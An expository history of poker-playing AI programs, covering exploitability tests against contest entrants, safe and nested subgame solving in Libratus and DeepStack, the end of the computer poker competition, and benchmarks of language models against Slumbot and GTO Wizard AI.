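Both versions of Hyperborean lost more than 4,700 mb/h to an exploiter that used only bets from their own abstractions. These losses did not come from translating unfamiliar bets, the explanation given in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* for the programs' losses. Giving the exploiter additional bet sizes raised the 2013 version's loss by about 300 mb/h and did not increase the 2014 version's loss. Lisý and Bowling attributed most of the damage to merging hands into buckets. Unfinished training could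 also have contributed, since Ganzfried and Sandholm mention a no-limit program that was exploitable for 800 mb/h inside its own abstract game. Lisý and Bowling thought this unlikely for recent programs but gave no figures for the ones they tested.

Translation was the main problem for the program without card abstraction. It beat local best response by 536 mb/h when both used the same four actions, but lost 2,403 mb/h when local best response could choose other bets. Choosing randomly between nearby sizes, roughly as Claudico did, reduced the loss only to 1,981 ± 224 mb/h. The program's win also shows why a good result in this test proves little, since a true best response using the same four actions would have beaten it by 90 mb/h.

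A team with limited memory could therefore use finer card buckets only by leaving out bet sizes, and an exploiter could take advantage of either coarse buckets or missing bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling concluded that a program close to equilibrium would require a "substantial paradigm shift".

The contest results gave almost no sign of this. In 2016, the winning margin in each match between the top three programs was less than 24 mb/h. Slumbot beat Act1, but the exploiter won up to 4,020 mb/h from Slumbot and up to 3,302 from Act1. A program could therefore beat its rivals narrowly while having a weakness more than a hundred times larger than its winning margin. The exploiter's winnings are only lower bounds on exploitability, so they do not prove that Act1 was less exploitable than Slumbot.

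### How much an opponent must know

An opponent at the table would probably win far less than local best response did, because local best response looks up how the program would respond with each of up to 1,326 hands for every bet size it considers. People see only the program's actions and the cards it shows at the end of some hands.

The match against Claudico suggests what opponents can find without that information. The professionals had watched Tartanian7 play beforehand, and on many nights they spent hours studying the day's hands for weaknesses. In *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI*, Les told Business Insider that Claudico limped with too many bad hands and so revealed when it was weak. Polk concluded that Claudico's biggest weakness was how it handled unfamiliar bets, and its designers found the same fault in their logs.

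Finding a weakness did not necessarily let the professionals profit from it. According to Ganzfried, the players' own analysis suggested that Claudico had made money overall on the hands it limped. The professionals won 91.6 mb/h overall, less than 3% of the exploiter's best result against Act1, the contest program from which it won least. The comparison is rough because nobody ran the exploiter against Claudico. The professionals' lead grew more slowly in the second half, when they knew more about Claudico, although luck or the changes to the program could explain this.

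The match therefore supports the view that losses of thousands of milliblinds require knowledge of the strategy. It does not show that the weaknesses were harmless in practice, since the professionals identified some of them within two weeks. Secrecy protects a program only while its authors control every copy, because anyone with a copy can find out how it would play each hand, as Lisý and Bowling did. They did not test how much their exploiter would win if it had to estimate the strategy from ordinary play.

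## 2017: Libratus, DeepStack and computation during play

Between November 2016 and January 2017, two programs beat professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em. DeepStack, built mainly at Alberta, won 486 mb/h from 33 players, and Carnegie Mellon's Libratus won 147 mb/h from four specialists. Both computed much of their strategy during each hand. Without that computation, Libratus was only about as strong as Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 contest winner.

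### Why part of a hand cannot be solved alone

Unlike a chess program, a poker program cannot ignore how a game reached the current position. Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain this in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* with a game called Coin Toss. Alice tosses a coin and only she sees how it lands. She can then sell the coin or play. Selling earns her $0.50 on average if the coin landed heads and costs her $0.50 if it landed tails. If she plays, Bob guesses how the coin landed. She loses $1 if he is right and wins $1 if he is wrong.

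If Bob guesses heads with probability q, playing is worth 1 − 2q to Alice when she has heads and 2q − 1 when she has tails. When q is 1/4, these values are +$0.50 and −$0.50, the same as selling, so Alice only breaks even. Bob cannot do better, because she can always break even by selling. If the two selling prices were swapped, Bob should guess heads three-quarters of the time, even though the part of the game where he guesses would be unchanged.

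Earlier programs that computed during play, such as GS2 and Claudico, assumed that the opponent had so far followed the program's stored strategy. Suppose that in Bob's stored strategy, Alice plays 3/4 of the time with heads and 1/2 of the time with tails. When she plays, he concludes that heads is 60% likely, so he always guesses heads. But if Alice knows this, she can sell with heads and play with tails, and earn $0.75 on average. Researchers call this method unsafe because the new strategy can be far more exploitable than the stored one.

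A safe method gives Alice an extra option when Bob solves the rest of the game. For each hand she might hold, she can either continue or take a payment equal to the most she could win with that hand against Bob's stored strategy. Bob looks for a strategy that never makes continuing worth more than the payment. He can always find one, because the stored strategy meets this condition. Alberta researchers published such a method in 2014, but safe methods did worse than unsafe ones in matches, so programs did not use them.

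### Libratus

Brown and Sandholm describe three parts of Libratus in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. The first was a "blueprint", a strategy they computed before the match for an abstraction of the whole game. The abstraction kept every hand separate before the flop and on the flop, but grouped the 55 million possible hands on the turn into 2.5 million buckets and the 2.4 billion on the river into 1.25 million. They computed the blueprint with a sampled form of CFR that usually skipped actions with very negative regret, which made it about three times faster.

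Libratus followed the blueprint only in the first two rounds. From the turn onwards, it computed a new strategy that distinguished every hand, and it used the blueprint only to estimate what each hand was worth. When an opponent made a bet missing from its abstraction, Libratus added that bet and solved the rest of the hand again. The researchers call this nested solving, and it avoided the translation errors that Claudico had made.

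They tested nested solving in a simplified game that ended after the flop betting. One player could bet half, three-quarters or all of the pot, but the other player's abstraction left out the three-quarter bet. Converting that bet to a size in the abstraction gave an exploitability of 1,465 mb/h, compared with 119 mb/h for nested solving.

Two changes helped safe solving work well in matches:

- **Estimated payments.** Older methods set Alice's payment to the most she could win against the stored strategy, which made Bob too cautious. Libratus used an estimate of what her hand would be worth if both sides played well. This gives up the strict guarantee, but if every estimate is within Δ of the true value, the result is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy that re-solving could have found.
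- **Allowance for earlier mistakes.** If Alice reaches the turn with a seven and a two of different suits, she has probably made a mistake by not folding earlier. Bob can let that hand win slightly more, provided the mistake still costs her money overall. He can then defend better against hands she is more likely to hold.

However, when Libratus first reached the turn, it used the unsafe method once, because that method needed less stored information and often worked well. It also changed its bet sizes at random by up to 8% from hand to hand, so opponents could not prepare for particular bets.

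The third part repaired gaps in the blueprint overnight. Libratus still rounded unfamiliar bets in the early rounds, so each day it looked for bet sizes that its opponents often used before the flop and that were far from any size in its abstraction. It chose three, computed responses to them, and added the responses that were accurate enough by morning. The professionals' search for weaknesses therefore guided which gaps Libratus filled first.

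Before the match, the researchers tested several versions against Baby Tartanian8.

| Version of Libratus | Result (mb/h) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint with adjustments such as removing unlikely actions | +18 ± 21 |
| Nested solving, using only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | +59 ± 28 |
| Full nested solving | +63 ± 28 |

Full nested solving did 71 mb/h better than the plain blueprint and 45 mb/h better than the adjusted one. The third row shows that most of the gain did not come from bets that Baby Tartanian8 failed to recognize.

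The team could not tell from these results how Libratus would do against people. In The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, Brown recalled that they could not afford to hire professionals for testing. Luck affected the matches against older programs so much that the team had no good estimate of the win rate, and they worried that people would find weaknesses that programs had missed.

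The match ran from 11 to 30 January 2017. Libratus played Jason Les and Dong Kim, who had both played Claudico, as well as Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou. The four players split $200,000 according to their results. Libratus beat each of them and won 147 mb/h over 120,000 hands. The reported p-value of 0.0002 implies a margin of error of roughly 80 mb/h, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. The calculation treats the hands as independent even though both sides adapted during the match, but this simplification could hardly account for such a large lead.

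### How much computing Libratus used

Brown writes in *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games* that Libratus's training used 3 million core-hours, at a cost of about $100,000, and that the program ran on 1,200 cores during play. Other accounts of the match give a total of about 15 million core-hours. The team used the Bridges supercomputer both to prepare the strategy and to play, according to PSC's *CMU Group Describes “Superhuman” Poker AI in Science* (2017).

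Computation during play cannot alone explain the difference, because 1,200 cores running nonstop for 20 days would use only 576,000 core-hours. The larger figure probably includes experiments and earlier versions, while Brown's covers the training of the final program. If so, training Libratus took about 1.5 times as much computing as training Baby Tartanian8 and less than half as much as training Cepheus.

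### DeepStack

In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) describe a program that solved the current situation each time it had to act, instead of storing a strategy for the whole game. It used each solution for one action and then discarded it. Between actions it kept only two lists. One gave the probability that DeepStack would hold each possible hand, given its actions so far, and the other gave the value its opponent could expect with each hand.

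DeepStack updated both lists after each of its own actions, using the strategy it had just computed. When a new public card appeared, it removed impossible hands and looked up the opponent's values for that card. It left both lists unchanged after an opponent's bet, so it never had to translate an unfamiliar bet into a familiar one.

Solving to the end of the hand at every decision would have taken far too long. Chess programs avoid this by looking a limited number of moves ahead and estimating the value of the resulting position. But the value of a poker position isn't fixed, because it depends on how often each player would reach it with each hand.

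Brown illustrates the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. In equilibrium, Alice plays rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, and each move is worth zero on average. A program that looked one move ahead and used those zeros would consider every strategy equally good. It might choose rock 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. Bob could then always play paper, and Alice's average result would be

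0.8 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = −0.6

Rock was worth zero only as long as Alice chose it 40% of the time. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) gives this dependence as the reason AlphaZero, a program for games such as chess and Go, is not sound in poker.

DeepStack used a neural network that took as input the pot size, the public cards and the probabilities of both players' hands. It returned a value for every hand each player could hold. CFR changes the probabilities on each iteration, so DeepStack had to run the network each time. The researchers trained one network on 10 million random situations from the turn that they had solved. They used it to help solve a million situations from the flop, and trained a second network on those.

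They proved that DeepStack's exploitability would be less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T

where ε is the largest error in the network's values, T is the number of CFR iterations, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The guarantee applies only if DeepStack considers every possible action. In practice it considered folding, calling, betting everything and two or three other bets, which gave up the guarantee but reduced each problem to about 10 million decision points. A single gaming graphics card could solve one in under five seconds.

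Between 7 November and 12 December 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack. DeepStack won 492 mb/h, or 486 mb/h after the AIVAT correction for luck. The researchers had asked each player for 3,000 hands, but only 11 finished. Against those 11, DeepStack won an estimated 394 mb/h. It beat ten of them by statistically significant margins, and its lead of 70 mb/h over the other was not significant.

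DeepStack's larger margin does not mean it was stronger than Libratus. Brown and Sandholm point out that DeepStack's opponents were not specialists in heads-up no-limit, and that nobody had shown it could beat the leading earlier programs. Only the top three players received prizes, so the others may have had less reason to play carefully.

Moravčík and colleagues also tested DeepStack against local best response, the exploiter that had heavily beaten four contest programs, and the exploiter lost by over 350 mb/h. This is good evidence that DeepStack had removed the weaknesses the exploiter could find, but a lower bound of zero on exploitability does not show that DeepStack was close to equilibrium.

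### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player no-limit hold'em, where an equilibrium strategy can lose. In June 2019 it played 10,000 hands over 12 days against 15 professionals, five at a time. They included Darren Elias, Chris Ferguson and Greg Merson (Fortune, 2019). After corrections for luck, its win was significant at the 95% level.

According to Brown, Pluribus cost less than $150 to train and ran on 28 processor cores without a graphics card. Libratus cost more than 600 times as much to train, though it played a game with fewer players. Brown explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Libratus always searched to the end of the hand, while a later program searched only a few moves ahead, which greatly reduced the computing it needed. Pluribus used this kind of limited search. It considered several ways play might continue after the point where the search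 stopped, which helped because poker positions have no fixed value.

### A competition of scaling models

In his 2026 Stanford lecture *RL for LLMs*, Brown said the Annual Computer Poker Competition "turned into a competition of scaling models". He meant that research groups mostly improved their programs by computing larger strategies in advance.

Brown gave a longer version in a talk, which TED Talks Daily released as the podcast episode *AI won't plateau — if we give it time to think* (2025). According to TwinMind's machine-made summary, *AI Won’t Plateau — if We Give It Time To Think*, Brown made his poker models about 100 times larger over his first three years of doctoral work. The 2015 program had played about a trillion hands in training but took only 10 milliseconds to act. Its opponents had played perhaps 10 million hands each, but they stopped to think about hard decisions. Letting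 a program think for 20 seconds improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times as long.

The description of the contest fits Carnegie Mellon's own winners in 2014 and 2016. It fits other years less well. Slumbot won in 2012 using cheap computers, and new ways of grouping hands improved programs without larger abstractions.

Poker programs were computing during play long before 2017. GS2 did so in 2006, and Claudico also computed part of its strategy during play. Libratus and DeepStack started computing earlier in the hand than Claudico, responded to the exact bets their opponents made, and handled their opponents' possible hands more reliably.

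### Where the 100,000-fold figure comes from

Brown's lecture cites his 2017 paper with Sandholm on safe and nested solving for a chart of "scaling in a medium-sized poker game". The paper's experiments used three simplified versions of hold'em with only a few bet sizes. Two versions ended after the flop betting and one after the turn betting. Brown and Sandholm kept every hand separate until the last round, where they sorted the hands into 200, 2,000, or 20,000 to 30,000 buckets. They then solved the last round again with every hand separate and measured exploitability exactly.

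The table gives exploitability in mb/h. "New method" is the version with the lowest exploitability in most of the tests, but its theoretical guarantee is weaker than that of the strictly safe methods.

| Game | Method for the last round | 200 buckets | 2,000 buckets | 20,000 (turn) or 30,000 (flop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop game | Stored strategy | 88.7 | 37.4 | 9.1 |
| | Unsafe re-solving | 14.7 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
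| | New method | 9.6 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Large flop game | Stored strategy | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| | Unsafe re-solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| | New method | 49.1 | 37.2 | 8.8 |
| Turn game | Stored strategy | 684.6 | 465.1 | 345.5 |
| | Unsafe re-solving | 130.4 | 86.0 | 79.3 |
| | New method | 113.3 | 83.2 | 70.7 |

In the small flop game, re-solving from a 200-bucket strategy gave an exploitability of 9.6, about the same as a stored strategy with 30,000 buckets. Re-solving therefore lowered exploitability about as much as a nearly 150-fold increase in buckets would have, and in the large flop game it matched an increase of around 100-fold.

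The advantage was greater in the turn game, where re-solving with 200 buckets was far better than storing a strategy with 20,000. A larger ratio has to be extrapolated. Using 100 times as many buckets roughly halved the exploitability of the stored strategy. At that rate, lowering it from 684.6 to 113.3 would take about 180,000 times as many buckets. A similar calculation starting at 20,000 buckets gives a factor of about 44,000. Brown's figure of 100,000 lies between these and probably comes from such an estimate.

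The trend cannot continue that far from 20,000 buckets, because the turn game has only 55 million different hands in its last round. A 2,760-fold increase would give every hand its own bucket, and a fully solved strategy would then have no exploitability. From 200 buckets, a 100,000-fold increase is possible, but the researchers tested increases of only up to 100-fold.

The comparison also varied only the number of buckets and the method of re-solving, so it did not measure the effect of 20 seconds of computation during play or of training for 100,000 times as long. A larger abstraction normally needs more training, so Brown may have counted the same increase twice.

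The relative benefit of computation during play differs in other games. According to the TwinMind summary, Brown also cited a 2021 study in which computing for ten times longer during play had about the same effect as increasing the model's size and training tenfold. The 2017 experiments strongly support the more modest conclusion that solving the last round again could help as much as making the abstraction at least 100 times larger.

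The older approach, unsafe re-solving, could also provide much of this benefit. In the turn game, it was nearly as good as the new method, but in the large flop game with 30,000 buckets, it made the strategy almost ten times more exploitable. The newer methods were valuable partly because they avoided such failures.

### Did the contest rules discourage thinking?

The contest's limits probably pushed entrants towards computing strategies in advance. Carnegie Mellon already had a river solver in 2015, but according to Sandholm, the processing limit ruled out anything so sophisticated in the 2016 contest. Libratus, by contrast, used 1,200 cores during play.

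Longer computation during play would also have been hard to fit with the number of hands the contest needed. At 20 seconds a hand, a match of 100,000 hands would take 23 days on one machine. A match between every pair of the 14 no-limit entrants of 2014 would have taken almost six years of machine time. With fewer hands, luck would have decided many of the closest matches.

Programs faced obstacles besides the contest's rules. Claudico re-solved only the river even in its match against professionals, which was outside the contest. Safe re-solving methods did not yet work well in matches, and nobody had published a good way to re-solve after an unfamiliar bet.

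How the contest measured success may have mattered as much as the processing limit. A program might have won few extra chips by being less exploitable when the other entrants did not look for weaknesses. Professionals did look for weaknesses, and Brown said that watching them think led him to investigate search. A higher processing limit might have brought these methods into use sooner, but researchers would still have had to develop the algorithms.

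### The parallel with language models

Brown, who now works at OpenAI, compares these results with language models that spend more computation on a question before answering. In *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, notes on the Stanford lecture, Liu describes poker and Go as earlier cases where planning when making a decision brought large gains.

Brown also described limits to this approach in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He said that a model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps, and that longer thinking costs more and slows experiments. He added that self-play leads to a useful strategy in two-player zero-sum games but not necessarily elsewhere. The poker experiments therefore cannot show how much a language model will gain from thinking longer.

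In the lecture, Brown argued that researchers should report a language model's score alongside the amount of computation it used to answer, because a score obtained with little computation can understate what the model can do. The same applies to the poker contest, which ranked programs under a tight limit on computation during play.

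## 2017 and after: the last contests and the tests that followed

Thirteen programs entered the 2017 no-limit contest, and Intermission won under both scoring rules. The contest ended soon afterwards. Researchers kept testing new programs against Slumbot, which its creator had put online. From 2025, several groups ran poker contests among language models.

### The 2017 results

The call for entries to a contest planned for January 2017 went out on the Annual Computer Poker Competition's mailing list in September 2016. In March an entrant asked on the list whether the contest had taken place. Waugh announced the results on 2 November 2017. He apologised for the delay and took sole responsibility, but explained that running the contest within its budget had taken "a non-trivial amount of work". For the same reason, he could not say when the benchmark server, which competitors used for test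 matches, would be available.

The table lists the top seven programs by bankroll, with scores in mb/h. Each runoff score is an average against only the programs ranked higher in the runoff.

| Program | Bankroll average | Runoff place | Runoff score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermission | 329.7 ± 10.8 | 1 | 0 |
| PokerBot5 | 327.1 ± 10.7 | 5 | −209.5 ± 10.8 |
| Feste | 305.3 ± 11.2 | 2 | −35.5 ± 8.5 |
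| HITCZ | 246.1 ± 13.0 | 3 | −67.5 ± 8.8 |
| RobotShark | 244.8 ± 12.0 | 4 | −48.1 ± 9.4 |
| ASHE | 138.5 ± 11.2 | 8 | −198.2 ± 13.9 |
| Slumbot | 34.1 ± 13.2 | 6 | −107.1 ± 12.8 |

Intermission's bankroll lead of 2.6 mb/h was significant at only about 65% confidence. It won the runoff much more clearly, beating the runner-up, Feste, by 35.5 mb/h.

PokerBot5 almost won on bankroll despite losing heavily to the four programs ranked above it in the runoff. It averaged 327 over 12 opponents, for a total of about 3,925. It lost about 838 to those four programs combined, so it must have won about 4,763 from the other eight, or 595 from each. By the same calculation, the four programs above it won an average of only about 396 from each of those eight. These figures are approximate because RobotShark and another program, Hugh, entered a different version under each rule.

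PokerBot5 was therefore much better than the strongest programs at taking chips from weak ones. It may have adapted to its opponents during play, or had a fixed style that happened to exploit their mistakes. It also had weaknesses that better programs profited from.

Slumbot came second in the 2016 runoff, only 12 mb/h behind Baby Tartanian8, but in 2017 it came sixth in the runoff and seventh on bankroll. Waugh's results do not give version numbers, so it is unclear whether Eric Jackson had entered the same program again. If he had, the new entrants were far better against it than Baby Tartanian8 had been, because the five programs above it won an average of 107 mb/h from it. By the calculation above, it also won only about 135 mb/h from the seven weaker programs that finished below it in the runoff.

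Waugh's announcement names no authors and describes no methods. Feste had played in the 2014 limit event, but no 2017 entrant used the names Hyperborean or Tartanian, under which Alberta and Carnegie Mellon had often won. The announcement also omits the size of Intermission's abstract game and the hardware behind it, so the result neither supports nor contradicts the old pattern of the largest computation winning.

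### The 2018 winner and the end of the contest

A further contest probably took place in 2018. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) names Slumbot as the winner, as do several later papers. However, the contest's mailing list contains no call for entries or results for 2018, so it is unclear how many programs Slumbot beat, or by how much. Jackson may have improved Slumbot since 2017, or the programs that beat it then may not have returned.

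Nobody announced on the list that the contest was over. The last thread, from December 2018, is about an apparent bug in the hand histories.

Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) write in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* that the contest ended in 2018 because its strict limits on computation no longer suited programs that reasoned during play. They work for GTO Wizard, a poker-training company, and were not writing on behalf of the organisers. Their explanation is plausible, since Spice and Froelich reported that Sandholm had complained about the processing limit in 2016.

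Money may have been another reason the contest ended. According to Waugh, the budget had delayed the 2017 results, and settling first place on bankroll was too expensive, but he did not say that the budget would end the contest. Longer computation during play would have added to the cost.

### Slumbot as a public opponent

Slumbot remained available on a website that Jackson had built for human players. According to *OpenHoldem*, it was the only no-limit program that researchers could test against online in 2020, although there were no open-source tools for doing so. In 2021 Jackson released an interface that let other programs play against it automatically.

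| Program | Hands | Win over Slumbot (mb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Baby Tartanian8 | Not stated | 36 ± 12 |
| DecisionHoldem, 2021 | About 20,000 | More than 730 |
| GTO Wizard AI, 2022 | 150,000 | 194 ± 41 |

The first result comes from *Depth-Limited Solving*. It is three times the margin in the 2016 runoff, so it probably comes from a different match and perhaps a different version of Slumbot. The same paper introduced Modicum, which its designers built with the computing resources of a typical laptop. Modicum searched a limited number of moves ahead during play, and it beat both Slumbot and Baby Tartanian8 by statistically significant margins. Carnegie Mellon had used about two million core-hours for Baby Tartanian8. But when Modicum's designers used a neural network instead of simulated play to estimate values at the end of its search, it lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 11 ± 10 mb/h.

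*OpenHoldem* tested four kinds of program against Slumbot. One that worked like DeepStack and one trained by reinforcement learning both won by large margins. A program that relied on CFR and a stored strategy lost, which the paper attributed to Slumbot's much finer abstraction. But a program with hand-written rules also beat Slumbot. The finer abstraction had evidently helped Slumbot against a similar program, but it did not keep it from losing to a simple rule-based one.

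*DecisionHoldem* (2022) gives no margin of error for its win. If luck affected both matches equally, GTO Wizard's margin of 41 over 150,000 hands implies a margin of about 112 over DecisionHoldem's 20,000 hands, so the win was almost certainly real. It was also remarkably large, since Slumbot lost nearly as much as it would have by folding every hand.

Provost and colleagues concluded from GTO Wizard AI's win over Slumbot that it was the strongest no-limit program. Their result does not establish this, because DecisionHoldem already had a much larger reported win over Slumbot. DecisionHoldem was not necessarily stronger either, since it may only have been better at exploiting Slumbot. Lisý and Bowling's simple exploiter had won up to 4,020 mb/h from the 2016 version of Slumbot.

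Some later tests used far too few hands. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), nine language models each played 100 hands against Slumbot, which the paper describes as close to equilibrium. By the same calculation as before, a match that short would have a margin of error of about 1,600 mb/h. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, appeared to win 1,535 mb/h, while OpenAI's GPT-5 lost 730. Qwen3-4B's apparent win was probably luck, since it was within the margin of error and the model failed to give a readable action in 79 of 258 attempts, each of which the test replaced with a check or call.

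### Language models against one another

In 2025 the website PokerBattle.ai ran a five-day no-limit contest among nine language models, with blinds of $10 and $20 in play money. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* names OpenAI's o3 as the winner. *AI Poker Tournament Results*, by SweetSoftPillow, reports that each model started with $100,000 and played 3,799 hands. The o3 model finished with $136,691 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $133,641, while Meta's Llama 4 lost everything. o3's lead was about 150 big blinds, which one or two large pots could have reversed.

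Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) did more to control for luck. Ten models played at one table in games of 100 hands, each starting with 100 big blinds and unable to buy more chips. They played each of ten prepared sets of cards with ten different seating plans, for a total of 10,000 hands, so different models received the same cards, as in duplicate play. Later additions brought the total to 17 models and 20,000 hands.

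A rating system called TrueSkill turned the finishing positions into an estimate of each model's skill and the uncertainty in that estimate. To choose opponents for a new model n, the designers scored each existing model a by

(σₐ + σₙ) · exp( −|μₐ − μₙ| / 30 )

where μ is estimated skill and σ its uncertainty. The score is highest for models of similar skill whose ratings are still uncertain, since games between them give the most information.

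OpenAI's GPT 5.2 came first with a rating of 1131.8, but Vals AI considered it only slightly better than models that cost a tenth as much. The results of single games were very noisy, and a model that finished first in one seating went out early in another.

*LLM Poker Arena* used heads-up matches instead. Each pair among six models played 1,000 hands, for 15,000 in all. GPT-5 won with an average of 1,433 mb/h. Its opponents lost about twice as much to it as they would have by folding every hand, so the result is stronger evidence that they played badly than that GPT-5 played well.

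The largest of these contests was held on Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle. Ten models played 900,000 mirrored hands, or 20,000 per pair if the hands were divided equally. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, also announced a knockout event for the top eight models on the poker leaderboard, to run from 2 to 4 February 2026. The announcement appeared on the first day, before there was a winner.

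Playing every pair often enough to separate close models is expensive, as it was for Waugh in 2017. Lanctot (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, reduced this cost by scheduling fewer matches between models whose order was already clear. The method estimates a strength s for each model and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

It then concentrates on the pairs whose order is still uncertain. In a test on ten games, some with hidden information, this reduced the number of matches by about 62%.

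### Contests for writing poker programs

Two other events were closer to the old contest, because entrants submitted programs instead of choosing each action themselves. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues asked language models to write poker programs and improve them in five stages. The programs then played a six-player round robin, which the researchers repeated several times to reduce the effect of luck. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the most successful programs. The best models tended to write balanced or aggressive programs, while weaker models tended to write more defensive ones.

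In November 2026 OpenAI, the investment firm Sequoia Capital and the trading firm Citadel Securities held a student tournament called No Limit. *Sequoia, OpenAI, and Citadel Host Pokerbot Tournament at Harvard* (Sreedhar, 2026) describes the Boston round on 9 November. Students had 60 minutes to build a program for a version of poker they had never seen, and the programs then played 10,000 simulated games. Students could use AI tools to write the code, and one competitor, Juliana Li, said it was possible to do well "with no idea what the poker variant even is". The top five teams from each of three regional rounds qualified for a final on 15 November with a $100,000 prize.

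An hour is too short for the months of computation that programs such as Slumbot and Tartanian7 required. The organisers were interested in what students chose to build, and the format gave students little chance of winning by solving a larger game.

### Language models against near-equilibrium play

The contests among language models ranked the models but did not measure how far each was from equilibrium. Provost and colleagues came closer to measuring this by having each model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates an equilibrium and computes its strategy during play. They kept the old contest's blinds and stacks and used AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck. The models had no calculators or other tools. Results are in mb/h, with margins of one standard deviation; 95% margins would be about twice as wide.

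| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −160 ± 30 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −178 ± 37 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −182 ± 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 ± 45 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −600 ± 151 |
| Always folds | −646 ± 33 |
| GPT-4o | −649 ± 150 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 ± 256 |
| Always checks or calls | −2,411 ± 262 |

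OpenAI's models improved a great deal in less than three years. GPT-4 lost about twice as much as a player who always folds, while GPT-5.3 lost a quarter as much as that player. But the first four results in the table are too close to rank, and more reasoning did not clearly help GPT-5.3. The extra-high setting cost $1,041 and the high setting $288, but their results differed by 22 mb/h, which is well within the margin of error.

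Some of the losses came from simple errors. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as if they matched. Others came from strategy. When its opponent raised before the flop, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could have guessed what it held. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* also found that language models could not compete with traditional poker algorithms. The language models' actions sometimes contradicted their reasoning.

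GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so it does not exploit predictable play. Provost and colleagues thought the language models were predictable and so probably highly exploitable. GPT-5.3's loss of 160 mb/h is therefore likely much smaller than its exploitability.

These results, the latest detailed ones against a near-equilibrium program, date from March 2026. GTO Wizard's undated *AI Poker Leaderboard* also states that no language model has beaten its program. Developers have released stronger models since March, so the figures may understate how well the best language models played by December 2026.

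## What a win over another program shows

When one program beats another, the loser is exploitable by at least the winning margin. The margin doesn't show how exploitable the winner is, so a team could beat its own previous entry every year without removing a weakness that all its entries shared.

### What follows from a margin

Let u(A, B) be program A's average winnings against program B over both seats. Poker is zero-sum, so u(B, A) = −u(A, B). B's exploitability is the most that any strategy σ can win from it:

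ε(B) = max over σ of u(σ, B)

The maximum that defines ε(B) includes A's own strategy, so if A wins x per hand on average, ε(B) is at least x. The same argument applied to A gives only ε(A) ≥ −x, which adds no information because exploitability is never negative. A may be close to equilibrium, or it may be more exploitable than the program it beat, as Rockhopper was when it won the 2010 runoff.

A draw can be just as uninformative. *OpenHoldem* gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors match between the equilibrium strategy and a player who always chooses rock. They break even, although one is unbeatable and the other loses every round to paper.

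A series of wins adds less evidence of a program's strength than it seems to. Suppose a team writes five versions of a program, and each new version beats the one before by 20 mb/h because it plays better before the flop. All five fold too often to a river bet of five times the pot. An opponent who made that bet at the right moments would win 300 mb/h from any of them, so each is exploitable for at least that much. The team's abstraction doesn't include the bet, so none of the five ever makes it, and the weakness doesn't affect the results of their matches.

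Contest teams often reused their solvers, bet sizes and methods of grouping hands, so their successive entries probably shared weaknesses. Programs from rival teams could share weaknesses too. According to the University of Alberta's *AAAI Computer Poker Championship* (2006), that year's runner-up, BluffBot, was a hobbyist's own version of Sparbot, the Alberta program behind Hyperborean.

### A cycle among the 2006 entrants

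The four programs in the 2006 bankroll event were Hyperborean, BluffBot, Monash BPP (from Monash University in Australia) and Teddy (by Morten Lynge of Denmark). Each pair played 40,000 hands in duplicate. The table shows the results that Littman and Zinkevich reported, in small bets per hand, for the program at the start of each row.

| | Hyperborean | BluffBot | Monash BPP | Teddy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
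| Hyperborean | – | +0.051 | +0.723 | +0.407 | +0.394 |
| BluffBot | −0.051 | – | +0.527 | −0.190 | +0.095 |
| Monash BPP | −0.723 | −0.527 | – | +1.168 | −0.027 |
| Teddy | −0.407 | +0.190 | −1.168 | – | −0.462 |

Teddy beat BluffBot, BluffBot beat Monash BPP, and Monash BPP beat Teddy. Luck does not explain this cycle, because the smallest of the three margins is more than six times its standard deviation.

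BluffBot came second and Teddy last, 0.56 apart, but this gap depended on Monash BPP. Without Monash BPP, Teddy would have finished narrowly ahead, averaging −0.109 to BluffBot's −0.120. The standard deviation of that difference is about 0.033, nearly three times the difference, so their order would have been uncertain.

Each program's worst result is a lower bound on its exploitability. The bound is 1.17 small bets per hand for Teddy, 0.72 for Monash BPP, 0.19 for BluffBot and zero for Hyperborean, which no entrant beat. A year later, one of Alberta's new CFR strategies beat Hyperborean by 106 mb/h, or about 0.11 small bets per hand. Hyperborean had not changed in the meantime, so it had the same weaknesses in 2006, but no program in that field could expose them.

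### Splitting the results into ratings and cycles

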